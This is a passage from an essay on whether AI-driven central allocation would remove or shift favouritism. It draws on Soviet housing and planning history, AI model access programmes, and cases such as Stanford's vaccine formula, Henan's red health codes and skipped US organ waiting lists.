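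The scenario leaves open whether the committee keeps its power. Some members might prefer to share it with Congress, or might expose colleagues who tried to seize it. Others might hold on because they feared what an investigation would reveal about their past. The scenario is a guess informed by about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and its creators say they are not recommending it. Kokotajlo's team has since published a plan that it does recommend, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence by ten years. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with Kokotajlo, the delay is meant to leave time to make AI safe, share its benefits and keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

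### Allocation by need

A government might also give up prices for more generous reasons. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that markets serve people who can pay, and that advertising influences what those people want. They argue that AGI might be able to do the calculations for a whole economy, which critics of planning usually say is impossible, and that societies could then supply goods according to need through universal public services. AI tools would work out a range of policies within environmental limits, and citizens would debate them and choose by direct vote.

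O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth school, which wants rich countries to stop treating economic growth as a goal. Few others have proposed anything similar. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* calls "universal basic services" an uncommon proposal and finds that the debate about sharing wealth after AGI is mainly about how much control over capital citizens should get.

The proposal explains how a society might choose its policies, but covers individual cases in much less detail. A vote can settle how many flats to build and who counts as being in need, but a person or system must still decide which family gets the flat by the park. In Hungary, such decisions favoured officials and professionals.

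People's needs may also be hard to determine. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, warns that an AI system can become very good at satisfying wants it has encouraged. Ruan is writing about preferences, but the same problem could apply to needs. If one system both advised people on how to live and assessed their needs, it could steer them towards needs that took few resources to meet.

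### Why money might last

In *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger Rudolf (2024) argues that AI would make money more important, contrary to those who expect it to stop mattering. The argument starts from the fact that rich people now struggle to buy talent. The rocket company Blue Origin began two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX has achieved far more. If AI could do the engineers' work, anyone with enough money could run as many copies of the best engineer as they liked. Money would then buy results more reliably, and people who live by their work would lose their bargaining power.

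Restrepo (2025) uses an economic model to reach a compatible conclusion about wages. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, a person's wage tends towards the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. If that cost were 500 dollars for a year of translation, few clients would pay a human translator much more. Growth then depends on adding computing power, and workers' share of national income tends towards zero.

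This helps Rudolf's case only for people who own capital. Everyone else would need an income, probably from the state. They might receive it in money and spend it in ordinary shops, but somebody would decide how much they got and could reduce it. Workers in a Chinese *danwei* (work unit) depended on it for their flats in a similar way.

Rudolf also expects prices to remain, because buyers and sellers use them to learn what is scarce. If many parties trade with one another, they will probably use prices, even if AI systems do all the trading and people never see the prices. Rudolf allows one exception, a single AI system that plans the whole economy. Kokotajlo's command economy could be that exception. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how concentrated control over AI will become.

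Even a single planner would need something like prices. Suppose it has 10 units of electricity. Each unit brings 5 points of benefit if used to heat homes, which need only 8 units, and 3 points if used in data centres. The planner sends 8 units to homes and 2 to data centres. An eleventh unit would add 3 points, which economists call the shadow price of electricity. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to calculate such values in the 1930s. The planner can use them without charging anyone, so a computer could plan with prices while households received their goods by rank or favour.

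Rudolf's other main argument is that owners rarely lose their property. According to Walter Scheidel's history *The Great Leveler*, governments have almost never reduced inequality drastically by choice, and the big reductions came from total war, revolution, state collapse and epidemics. Rudolf adds that during a race to build AI, countries and companies would need investors too badly to take their wealth. The Soviet Union fits Scheidel's pattern, since the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of industry amid a world war, a revolution and a civil war. Soviet history therefore gives little reason to expect an ordinary government to do the same, unless AGI is a comparable shock.

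Connections would matter in Rudolf's future too. The Intelligence Curse, an essay series that includes a later version of the argument, describes a future where people explain why somebody is powerful by saying "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". Some of the biggest post-Soviet fortunes also began with connections. Even if money decided who got what for centuries, its distribution would still reflect who had been close to an AI company at the right time.

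Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, doubts that such fortunes would last. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax them until they grew more slowly than the economy. If r is the yearly return after tax and g is the economy's growth rate, a fortune whose owner spends nothing changes as follows:

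share of all wealth after t years = starting share × [(1 + r) / (1 + g)]^t

If total wealth grows as fast as the economy, a fortune that earns 3 percent a year while the economy grows 5 percent would shrink to about 38 percent of its original share of total wealth in fifty years. But this requires a government that is still able, and willing, to tax the owners of AI.

### Would property mean the same thing?

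Economists usually take that kind of government for granted. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) complains that their models of the world after AGI change a few numbers and leave the institutions alone. A property right is often just an entry in a database run by a state or company, and it has value because the state is able and willing to enforce it. Predicting that property will survive therefore also means predicting who will govern.

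Kulveit has similar doubts about other basic ideas, including separate parties who trade. We can count people and companies, but AI systems can copy themselves, merge or run as thousands of instances. It is unclear whether a thousand copies of one model would be a thousand traders or a single planner, and Rudolf's argument about prices depends on the answer.

The future of companies is just as uncertain. The economist Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that companies exist because giving orders is sometimes cheaper than making contracts. Inside a company, managers allocate desks, staff and equipment without selling them to each other. AI could make both much cheaper, so Kulveit thinks companies could change in unpredictable ways. The economy might have more trade, or a few enormous organisations run by managers' orders.

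Kulveit also imagines an analysis that ignores ten questions, each of which could overturn its conclusion. If the usual assumption on each question has a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the answers are likely to go together. For example, a state that keeps its courts will probably protect property and enforce contracts too. The same arithmetic would count against any detailed forecast of a command economy, including *AI 2027*.

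The objection about property is harder to answer, and part of Rudolf's essay strengthens it. Rudolf argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need their work, and will have less reason to do so once AI can replace it. If so, states would also have less reason to respect the savings of people they no longer need. Investors would be safer while the race for AI lasted, since governments would want their money, but that protection could end with the race.

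### What abundance would leave scarce

If AI made enough of everything, it might hardly matter whether people used money. Rudolf estimates that if the wealth of American billionaires doubled sixteen times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. In an economy that doubled every few months, sixteen doublings would take only a few years.

But some goods cannot double like that. Ruan thinks energy, land, minerals, computing power and positional goods may still be limited after AGI. Astral Codex Ten adds authentic objects from before AGI, and suggests it would do little harm if some people had more of these prestige goods than others.

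That seems right for antiques but less convincing for a place to live, since some people from the Soviet provinces married to get a Moscow residence permit. A seat on the committee in *AI 2027* would also be a positional good, and its members could decide how everyone else lived.

Greater wealth can also make a scarce good more valuable to whoever hands it out. Suppose a city has 1,000 flats overlooking a park. The marginal buyer would pay 1 million dollars for one, which is also the official price, so there is no scarcity rent. Then everybody becomes a hundred times richer and is still willing to spend the same share of their wealth on the view. The marginal buyer would now pay 100 million dollars. If the official price stays the same, the scarcity rent on each flat rises from zero to 99 million dollars.

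The city could raise the price to 100 million, and the flats would go to the people with the most money. If it kept the price low, the official who assigned the flats could do far bigger favours than before, even though everyone now had plenty of food and clothes. Cash might make a poor bribe in such a rich society, so people with something scarce to offer would be more likely to trade it for something else scarce, as the surgeon and the union chairman did.

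Unlike a view of the park, energy and computing power can be produced in greater quantities, but they could still run short because AI would keep finding new uses for both. If growth depends on computing power, as in Restrepo's model, whoever allocates it can decide which disease researchers study first or which town gets a new factory. People could have everything they wanted from the shops and still have to ask the allocator for medical research or a factory.

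### Who gets the most capable AI now

AI companies already choose who may use some of their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

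The company's stated reason was security. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted the organisations that defend important software to have them first. Ability to pay mattered less than usual, because the company set aside up to 100 million dollars in usage credits.

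In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places in the project for about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious software flaws.

This resembles the rules of need and merit in Soviet housing, with some discretion over who gets in. It is not evidence of favouritism. Amazon and Google are large investors in Anthropic, but they also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, so an impartial committee would probably have chosen them too. Lazarev and Gregory could test Molotov's commission for favouritism because the refused petitions had survived. Similarly, a list of the organisations that Anthropic turned down would help show whether equally important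 applicants did worse if they had no ties to the company.

Being selected for the programme can give a company an advantage even when nobody intends it. A bank in the programme could fix a flaw in its software before a competitor outside the programme had heard of it. Anthropic has promised to share what it learns with the whole industry, which should reduce that advantage. Repairs to open-source software should also reduce it, because anyone can use them.

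Selected users of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon mainly benefited by getting access earlier. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), when only those users could try it. About five weeks later, by 3 December, it was available across Google's AI products, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*. The selected users had in effect moved up a queue, though the wait was short compared with Soviet queues.

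Google has a separate programme for people who want to try unreleased features of its Gemini app. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* reports that places are limited, that people have to apply, and that Google wants "power users" who enjoy testing and giving feedback. These criteria fit the purpose, but many applicants could meet them, which leaves Google free to choose who gets in.

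AI companies buy or rent computing power with money, but managers then decide which teams may use it, as Coase's theory would suggest. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to work out over four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Soviet factory directors could likewise struggle to get the steel that the plan had allotted them. The team's difficulty need not have involved favouritism, since OpenAI also needed computing power to train new models and run a very popular chatbot.

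## Which causes of favouritism would AI planning remove?

Favouritism in the planned economies had at least five causes. Planners could not compute a consistent plan, subordinates sent them false reports, the state priced goods below their worth, clerks could choose whom to serve, and rulers wanted to decide cases themselves. A capable AI planner could compute such a plan. It would help less with false reports and underpricing, and it could make favouritism easier for rulers.

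### Computing a consistent plan

In a consistent plan, factories make enough of each good for the final users and for the other factories that need it. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal uses up a tenth of a tonne of steel. Final users need 80 tonnes of steel and 150 of coal. Making those amounts would itself use up 15 tonnes of steel and 40 of coal, so the planner raises the targets to 95 and 190. The higher targets take more inputs in turn, and the sums only work out at 100 and 200. Economists write this as

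x = Ax + d

where x is the output of each good, d is what final users need, and A is a table of the inputs that each good requires. A planner who stopped after one correction would set both targets 5 percent too low, and some factory would have to send out a tolkach to find the missing steel.

Soviet planners had to reconcile tens of thousands of balances. In a 1990 foreword to *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (Mises, 1920), Yuri Maltsev recalls the economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that a complete plan for a single year would take 30,000 years to work out, even with computers. Modern computers can solve very large systems of balance equations, so AI planners would have little trouble with this part of the work.

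It is less clear that difficulty with calculation held Stalin's planners back. Gregory and Harrison describe the regime as "indifferent to calculation". In 1929 Stalin made it plain that he had no interest in balances that limited his freedom of action, and a purge of Gosplan removed people who argued for realistic targets.

Later leaders did consider the idea. In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network, later known as OGAS, to help manage the economy. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* says it failed because the authorities did not expect to recover the cost, which was equivalent to more than a trillion of today's dollars. The historian Benjamin Peters gives a more political explanation in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). The finance ministry and the statistical administration fought over who would control the network, and other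 ministries preferred to build their own systems. The state ended up with many separate computer centres and no national network. If Peters is right, officials blocked a tool for better planning partly to protect their own power, and an AI planner could meet the same resistance.

### What the planner needs to know

A consistent plan can still be wasteful. One plan could use steel for bridges and another could use the same steel for tractors, and both might be consistent. Mises argued that a socialist planner could not tell which was better. Consumer goods would have prices, because people could still trade them with one another, even for money. But the state would own every mine and machine and never sell them, so these would have no prices, and nobody could compare the costs of two ways of making something.

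Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could find prices by trial and error. They would start with any set of prices, raise the price of whatever ran short and lower the price of whatever piled up. In an essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and called the market "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He still thought some problems would be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people actually bought.

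Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had objected that such calculations start from facts nobody has. If one person knew all the resources, techniques and wants in a society, finding the best plan would be a matter of logic. In practice a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is standing idle. Statistics can't carry this knowledge to a central office, because they lump together things that differ in place and quality. Prices carry enough of it to be useful. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without knowing why it is scarce.

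Computing a plan is therefore a different task from learning what people know and want, but it is easy to confuse the two in a simulation. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a computer planner with two kinds of simulated market in fifteen invented economies. The score combined unmet needs, inequality, corruption and other failings, and lower was better. The planner had the lowest score every time, averaging about 0.10 against 0.27 for the better market. But the planner started with the table of inputs that every industry needed. In a typical run, about 41 percent of industries in the market version had no firm. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Fernández Salguero accepts that the result does not show that planning is superior.

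### Can AI collect local knowledge?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection in two ways. It can turn local know-how into data, so that a distant head office learns from sales records which customer likes peppermint ice cream. It also lets one office process far more data. Their model compares a head office that owns all N branches of a business with managers who each own their branch. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

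λ > (N / K) × [1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1)]

K is the number of branches head office can track, λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could get without head office. With 100 branches and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 2.4 if head office can track only 50 branches, but only 1.2 if AI lets it track all 100.

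A business like this can look up the price of flour, but the planner of a whole economy could not. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside companies works only because markets outside them supply prices. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, also doubts that their model extends to command economies. Goldfarb points out that a café chain's headquarters has its own know-how in marketing and supply, and that AI could give that know-how to café owners, who would then no longer need the chain.

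Other critics say that much of the knowledge does not exist until people trade. Boettke and Giguère (2026), in *Markets and Machines*, argue that prices come from real bargaining, so an algorithm cannot collect them beforehand. Cosmos Institute gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Even Thinking Machines, an AI company, has cited Hayek against central planning, in a statement that DBx's economics blog (2026) quotes with approval.

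These replies are stronger for new products than for flats and meat. Soviet planners knew that families wanted flats. An AI planner could question every household at length about its wants and try out new products on a small scale. But it still wouldn't give people a reason to answer honestly, because, unlike buyers, they could ask for a bigger flat without giving up anything else.

The dispute matters for favouritism because someone has to fill the gaps in the planner's information. Hayek concluded that planners would have to leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". If the AI has no record of whose roof leaks, a local inspector has to report it, and the inspector gains influence over who gets repairs.

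### False reports

Soviet officials often hid knowledge that planners needed. Ministries offered Gosplan modest targets while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories, and they withheld figures, citing national security. Gregory and Harrison explain that Stalin relied on Gosplan to tell him the truth because, unlike the ministries, it did not have to answer for results. Hayek had foreseen this difficulty and, according to the 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, thought Lange's scheme would need an army of controllers to check the managers' calculations.

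AI could do much of the controllers' work. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, so head office could see each item's sales as they happened. A planner with similar records for every warehouse would soon notice if a factory falsely claimed to have no steel. But people would still install the meters and measure the rooms, and insiders have fed false data to automated systems before.

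Penalties for lying work less well when people coordinate their lies. In Fernández Salguero's simulation, exaggerating brought no benefit because audits punished it, but the simulation did not test groups that agreed on a story. Soviet managers and workers regularly covered for one another. After the war, for example, managers under-reported lateness and absence to keep their workers' goodwill.

### Prices below what goods are worth

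An AI planner could estimate what each rationed good is worth, and the government could then charge that much. But the Soviet government left cars too cheap for decades, even though this was obvious without AI. Lange mentions one reason a government might hesitate to change prices: every change helps some people and hurts others, who may resist.

If the government knows the right price and charges less, the scarcity rent remains. Mises gives an example without money. Suppose people trade one cigar for five cigarettes, but the distribution office treats a cigar as worth three. Anyone who receives a cigar instead of three cigarettes can swap it and end up two cigarettes ahead. Mises used this to show that the office would have to follow people's own exchange rates. The example also shows how favours could survive in a moneyless economy, because whoever decides who gets the cigars gives each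 recipient a gain of two cigarettes per cigar.

An AI system could correct the cigar rate every day by tracking what people swap. It could not do this for hospital beds or school places if people are not allowed to trade them. Governments often ban such trades so that need counts for more than wealth. As a result, the goods with the best case for rationing are also the ones whose worth is hardest to observe.

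### From the clerk to the designer

Clerks would lose the most discretion. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan," said its co-founder Debbi Fields, as quoted by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. At Walmart, managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock and how much of it. A Soviet shop assistant under such a system would have found it much harder to put aside a winter coat for a dentist.

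Somebody still has to decide what the system does. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how the handling of Dutch student grants and traffic fines was automated. Officials had once judged each file themselves. Later they entered the details on a screen that guided the decision, and eventually computers handled most cases from start to finish. Much of the clerks' discretion passed to the people who turned the law into software, because a program needs a definite rule even where the law is vague. For example, designers might have to decide whether a student who lives with an aunt lives at home, and their answer would apply to every such student rather than only to the one whose file a clerk was judging.

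A designer can therefore do a great deal for a whole group. Suppose a housing system gives applicants one point for each year they have waited, and a designer adds three points for "responsible workers", the vague category that helped some Soviet citizens get extra space. Everyone in the category moves ahead by three years without having to contact the housing office. Helping a single friend is harder because a rule covers everybody who fits it, though a designer could write a category so narrow that only the friend qualifies. If the government publishes the rule, outsiders can at least read and challenge it, which they could not do with a private favour.

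The Dutch systems applied fixed rules, whereas an AI model that reads applicants' letters and weighs their circumstances makes a judgment in each case, as a clerk does. Some of the clerk's discretion then passes to the model, and the people who train and instruct it can influence thousands of judgments without writing any rule that an outsider could read.

### Rulers who want to decide

Molotov's commission may have avoided rules because nobody is grateful for something a rule guarantees. Hayek predicted in 1944 that a totalitarian government could not tie itself to general rules, and Gregory and Harrison conclude from the archives that he was right. Better information would not have changed what such rulers wanted. Acemoglu (2023) notes that Stalin had enough information about Ukraine's grain and used it to take as much of the grain as possible.

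AI could also remove the limit that a ruler's time places on his favouritism. Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings in 1934, enough to consider about 20,000 requests at five minutes each, in a country of more than 150 million people. In September 1933 he complained that paperwork was piling up to his chest. A few weeks later he berated the Politburo for not following his distribution of tractors exactly. Because he could not decide everything, he had to delegate, and his subordinates looked after their own ministries and regions. An AI allocator that had learned a ruler's preferences could apply them to every tractor and every flat.

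Subordinates sometimes used their freedom to protect people. Rural police and courts sheltered young people who had run away from factories and technical schools, but high-level patrons also protected embezzlers. A single AI system that followed the centre's instructions everywhere would protect neither group.

*The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2021) warns that collecting information in one place makes it easier to concentrate authority there, which can lead to inequality and corruption. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political danger depends less on centralisation than on whether anyone can hold the centre to account. Goldfarb expects competition between AI developers to limit their power, but competition would help little in a country where the government ran the only allocator.

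### Would only the back door close?

Automation could thus end the favours that ordinary people got through connections while leaving privilege at the top. Suppose that in the earlier example of a city with 100 flats and 1,000 applicants, 40 applicants know a clerk and 10 know a minister. Clerks give 15 flats to the first group, the minister gives 5 to the second, and the other 80 are allocated by a lottery open to everyone still without a flat. An AI system then replaces the clerks, and their 15 flats go into the lottery.

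| Applicant | Chance with clerks | Chance with AI, minister keeps 5 flats | Chance with AI, no reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the minister | 54.1% | 54.8% | 10% |
| Knows a clerk | 42.6% | 9.5% | 10% |
| Knows neither | 8.2% | 9.5% | 10% |

Ending favours from clerks would slightly benefit people with no connections, so it would not harm ordinary people as a whole. The clerks' friends would lose nearly everything they had gained from the connection, while the minister's friends would lose nothing, so the remaining advantage would belong to a smaller group with more power.

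Some ordinary people would get favours through new connections, such as a cousin who maintains the software or a neighbour who hears appeals. But a city needs far fewer people in these jobs than shop assistants, so fewer families would know one.

The minister's position could also be weaker than the table suggests. Soviet officials needed other people to carry out their favours, including the clerk who answered the telephone. An AI system could refuse such requests, or record every override for others to see. But neither would restrain a minister who could order the system to make an exception and leave it out of the record.

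No planned economy has tested any of this, because the Soviet Union never built its network. Mrs. Fields and Walmart show that automation can take decisions away from local managers, but neither company was rationing scarce goods among people who badly needed them. The prediction about clerks is fairly safe, since a clerk who cannot withhold anything has no favour to sell. Whether privilege survives at the top depends more on the government than on the software. Dutch courts and parliament could overrule the designers of the student-grant system, but the people who petitioned Molotov had no court to turn to.

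If the back door closed but the minister's reserve survived, people might also become less willing to tolerate the reserve, since, according to Barsukova, favours helped keep Soviet citizens from protesting. They could object only if they knew it existed.

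## How have insiders bent automated allocation?

When a computer replaces the clerks who used to hand out flats, people can still influence who gets one at five points in the process.

| Point of influence | What an insider could do in a city where a computer assigns flats |
|---|---|
| Setting the goal and weights | Give extra points to a category that includes friends |
| Entering the records | Write down a family's room as smaller than it is |
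| Granting overrides | Move a family up the list after a telephone call |
| Handing over the goods | Give the keys to somebody else |
| Running and updating the system | Change the program, or the log of what it did |

Four cases from the 2020s involve at least one of these points: a Californian hospital's vaccine formula, a Chinese city's health codes, American organ waiting lists, and an AI "minister" in Albania. The first three used fixed rules rather than an AI model that makes judgments, so we can't learn from them whether such models themselves favour some people.

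### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to choose which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of its more than 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who did much of the bedside work with COVID patients. In a protest letter, the residents said that some senior doctors on the list had worked from home since March.

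Eileen Guo and Karen Hao published the formula in MIT Technology Review a few days later. It gave more points to older staff, with a bonus for anyone over 65 or under 25, and most residents were between those ages. It also gave points for how common COVID had been among people in the same job and department, but not for treating COVID patients. Residents rotate between departments, so they had no fixed location to enter into the calculation, according to a chief resident's email reported by ProPublica. Residents got points for being in the top group under state guidelines, but apparently not enough to make up for the rest.

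A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much a missing entry can matter. Suppose staff get 0.01 points per year of age and up to 1 point for their department's infection rate. A 64-year-old manager who works from home, in a department that scores 0.2, gets 0.84 points. A 30-year-old resident with no department on file gets 0.30. Without the points for age, the resident would still rank lower, with 0 points to the manager's 0.2. If the resident's months on a COVID ward were recorded and earned 0.8 points, the resident would have 1.10 points and rank first.

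So the fault lay partly in the weights and partly in the records. No evidence has emerged that anyone meant to keep the vaccine from residents, and Stanford said that ethicists and infectious-disease experts had worked on the formula for weeks. But a designer who wanted to favour senior staff might have produced much the same list, so we can't tell from the list alone whether anyone intended that result.

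According to the residents' letter, Stanford's leaders learned of the problem on a Tuesday and released the list later that week without correcting it. After the residents protested on the Friday, the leaders apologised and promised to change the plan. This looks like a design error that people in charge were slow to fix, perhaps because the error did not put them at the back of the queue.

### Red codes in Henan

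During the pandemic, people in China had to show a health code on their phones to take a train or enter a public building. A green code let them through, while a red one meant they had to isolate. In April 2022, several rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, and many found that their codes had turned red although they had no known contact with the virus.

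On 22 June, Zhengzhou's Communist Party discipline commission announced that two officials had decided, without authority, to give depositors red codes, and that three other people had carried this out. The commission counted 1,317 depositors with red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned a code on entering the city. The other 871 had not been in Zhengzhou, but had scanned a Zhengzhou code that somebody sent them. The more senior of the two officials lost his posts, the other was demoted, and the three others received lighter penalties. Since the commission belonged to the same Party organisation as the officials, its finding that they had acted on their own deserves some caution.

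The officials overrode the system and recorded the override as a health record. This was more effective than the telephone calls that moved football players' families up Soviet housing lists, because the person who took such a call knew it was a request for a favour. A railway guard in Zhengzhou saw only a red code, and would have turned the depositor away believing that this protected other passengers.

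### How often American organ lists are skipped

More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ. For each donated organ, a computer finds the compatible patients and ranks them by how sick they are, how long they have waited, how near they live and other factors. A nonprofit called an organ procurement organisation then has to offer the organ to the first patient's doctor. If that doctor declines, the nonprofit offers it to the next patient's doctor, and so on down the list.

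*Organ transplant system 'in chaos' as waiting lists are ignored* (2025), a New York Times investigation carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes how procurement organisations came to skip large parts of the waiting lists. They typically do this through an "open offer", choosing a hospital and letting it give the organ to any of its patients. *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, defines the practice as any offer, acceptance or transplant that departs from the ranking and does not follow policy.

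This used to be rare. Justin Wilkerson, who chairs the OPTN group working on the problem, says the rate rose from about 1 percent in 2019 to about 18 percent in 2024. The Times counted nearly 20 percent for 2024. *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 22.6 percent for kidneys alone.

The rate has since fallen somewhat. A federal dashboard put it at 15.2 percent in June 2025, still about one transplant in seven (*HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, Becker's Hospital Review). In April 2026 the OPTN board heard that early data showed a reduction since 2025, but the meeting summary gives no number (OPTN, 2026).

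All these figures depend on what staff record. Current or former employees at 14 procurement organisations told the Times that their organisations obscured open offers. Many telephoned doctors directly, which kept the details out of the central system. Others always entered "time constraints" as the reason for skipping patients, even when it was false.

HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees the network, described another problem in a letter to it. A hospital would accept a kidney for one patient and then decide to give it to a different one. The procurement organisation would typically change the first patient's "yes" to a "no", so the final record showed a refusal for a patient whose hospital had accepted the kidney.

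HRSA noted in an earlier memo (2025) that the network had no administrative definition of an offer, and that some offers might be missing from the data. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition* concludes that nonstandard codes hide some of the skipping. The true rate may therefore be higher than the official one, and part of any fall could come from changes in how staff record their decisions.

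### Why organisations skip patients

Procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs. Hospitals turn down many organs they are offered, partly because regulators and insurers judge them on how many patients survive the first year. A kidney lasts up to 48 hours outside the body, so a long series of refusals can ruin it. Neergaard (2026) reported in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* that about one donated organ in five goes unused. If a kidney would otherwise be wasted, giving it to a hospital that will take it helps one patient and does the others little harm.

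The organisations also had their own reasons. In 2020 Congress criticised them for wasting organs, and regulators began to grade them, with the worst due to lose their contracts from 2026. Hospitals pay a set fee for each organ, so the organisations save on staff when a search is shorter. One organisation in St. Louis required open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then lowered the threshold to eight and later six, although the average transplant takes place after 20 hours.

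A change in how patients are ranked may have contributed to the rise in skipping. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* notes that other researchers attribute the rise partly to a new rule that ranks kidney patients by whether they are inside a circle around the donor hospital. The heads of two procurement organisations also blamed new rules for leaving them less time. But the contractor that ran the system found that organs were not travelling much further than before.

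Yu and colleagues checked whether the skipped kidneys were really hard to place by studying 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in the proper order and the other out of order. Two kidneys from the same donor should be of similar quality, and a hospital had accepted one of each pair through the normal process.

In 2020 the organisations typically reached the 393rd place on the list before they began skipping patients for the second kidney. By 2024 they typically reached only the 28th. The quality of these kidneys had hardly changed, and recipients of the two kidneys survived about equally well, so skipping patients this early was probably unnecessary for most of the second kidneys. However, the pairs are not perfectly matched, since about 58 percent of the kidneys given out of order were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant.

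OPTN also argues that the share of organs going unused has risen along with the skipping. This is weaker evidence, because over the same years the procurement organisations recovered more organs from older and sicker donors, and hospitals would have refused many of those organs anyway.

The health department advised OPTN that the rule against wasting organs lets hospitals, but not procurement organisations, depart from the list. Hospitals may use the rule only when the organ would otherwise go to waste.

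### Who gains from an open offer

The pairs also show who received the kidneys.

| Recipients, 2020–2024 | Kidney given in order | Kidney given out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Typical place on the list | 9th | 462nd |
| Typical time on dialysis, for those who had needed it | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
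| White | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |

Some of this gap would exist without any skipping. Under the rules, the second kidney would still have gone to somebody further down the list, and people further down have usually waited less. But 462nd place is far below ninth. The Times found a similar pattern across all organs. White people made up 39 percent of those registered and received 46 percent of all transplants in 2024, but 50 percent of those for which patients were skipped.

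Hospitals benefit too, because open offers bring them more transplants and revenue and let them choose healthier patients, who improve their survival figures. In recent years, about 80 percent of donated hearts went to people sick enough to be in hospital, but when organisations skipped the list the share was under 40 percent. At least 16 hospitals keep "hot lists" of patients to call when an open offer comes. One says its list contains people who have agreed to accept lower-quality organs, which would be a fair reason to call them.

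Hospitals therefore try to stay on good terms with procurement organisations. One doctor told the Times that his boss had visited every organisation on the East Coast, much as a Soviet factory sent its tolkach to sit with suppliers. In north-east Ohio, the procurement organisation Lifebanc sent more of the organs it allocated out of order to the Cleveland Clinic than to all other hospitals combined. Employees said this began after Lifebanc hired leaders who had worked at the clinic and signed a contract to pay the clinic for medical advisers. Lifebanc replied that it favours hospitals that are likely to accept. Another nearby hospital accepts organs at a higher rate than the clinic, and Lifebanc said it makes open offers there too. The clinic said it does not control allocation.

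A patient at a favoured hospital benefits without knowing anybody, as did a Chinese worker whose factory answered to a high level of government. A researcher told Neergaard that a kidney patient may get a transplant 16 times faster at one hospital than at another, though hospitals differ in skill and caution as well as in contacts. Patients can in principle move to a better-placed hospital, but most do not know what to ask, and not all could travel.

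A hospital that already has an organ can sometimes keep it for its own patient, even when someone elsewhere ranks higher. In April 2024, a kidney from a donor in Texas was an excellent match for Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old in Michigan who had waited nearly ten years and was first on the list. The kidney was already at a hospital in Illinois, which had planned to transplant it along with other organs. When that operation was cancelled, the Texas organisation handling the donation let the hospital keep the kidney, and the hospital gave it to a man 3,557 places below Marcus. The kidney had been outside the body for only about ten hours, so there was time to send it to Michigan. The organisation said it had acted in good faith.

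Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after coming close to the top of a transplant list and being skipped. Some of their doctors might have refused the organ even if it had been offered.

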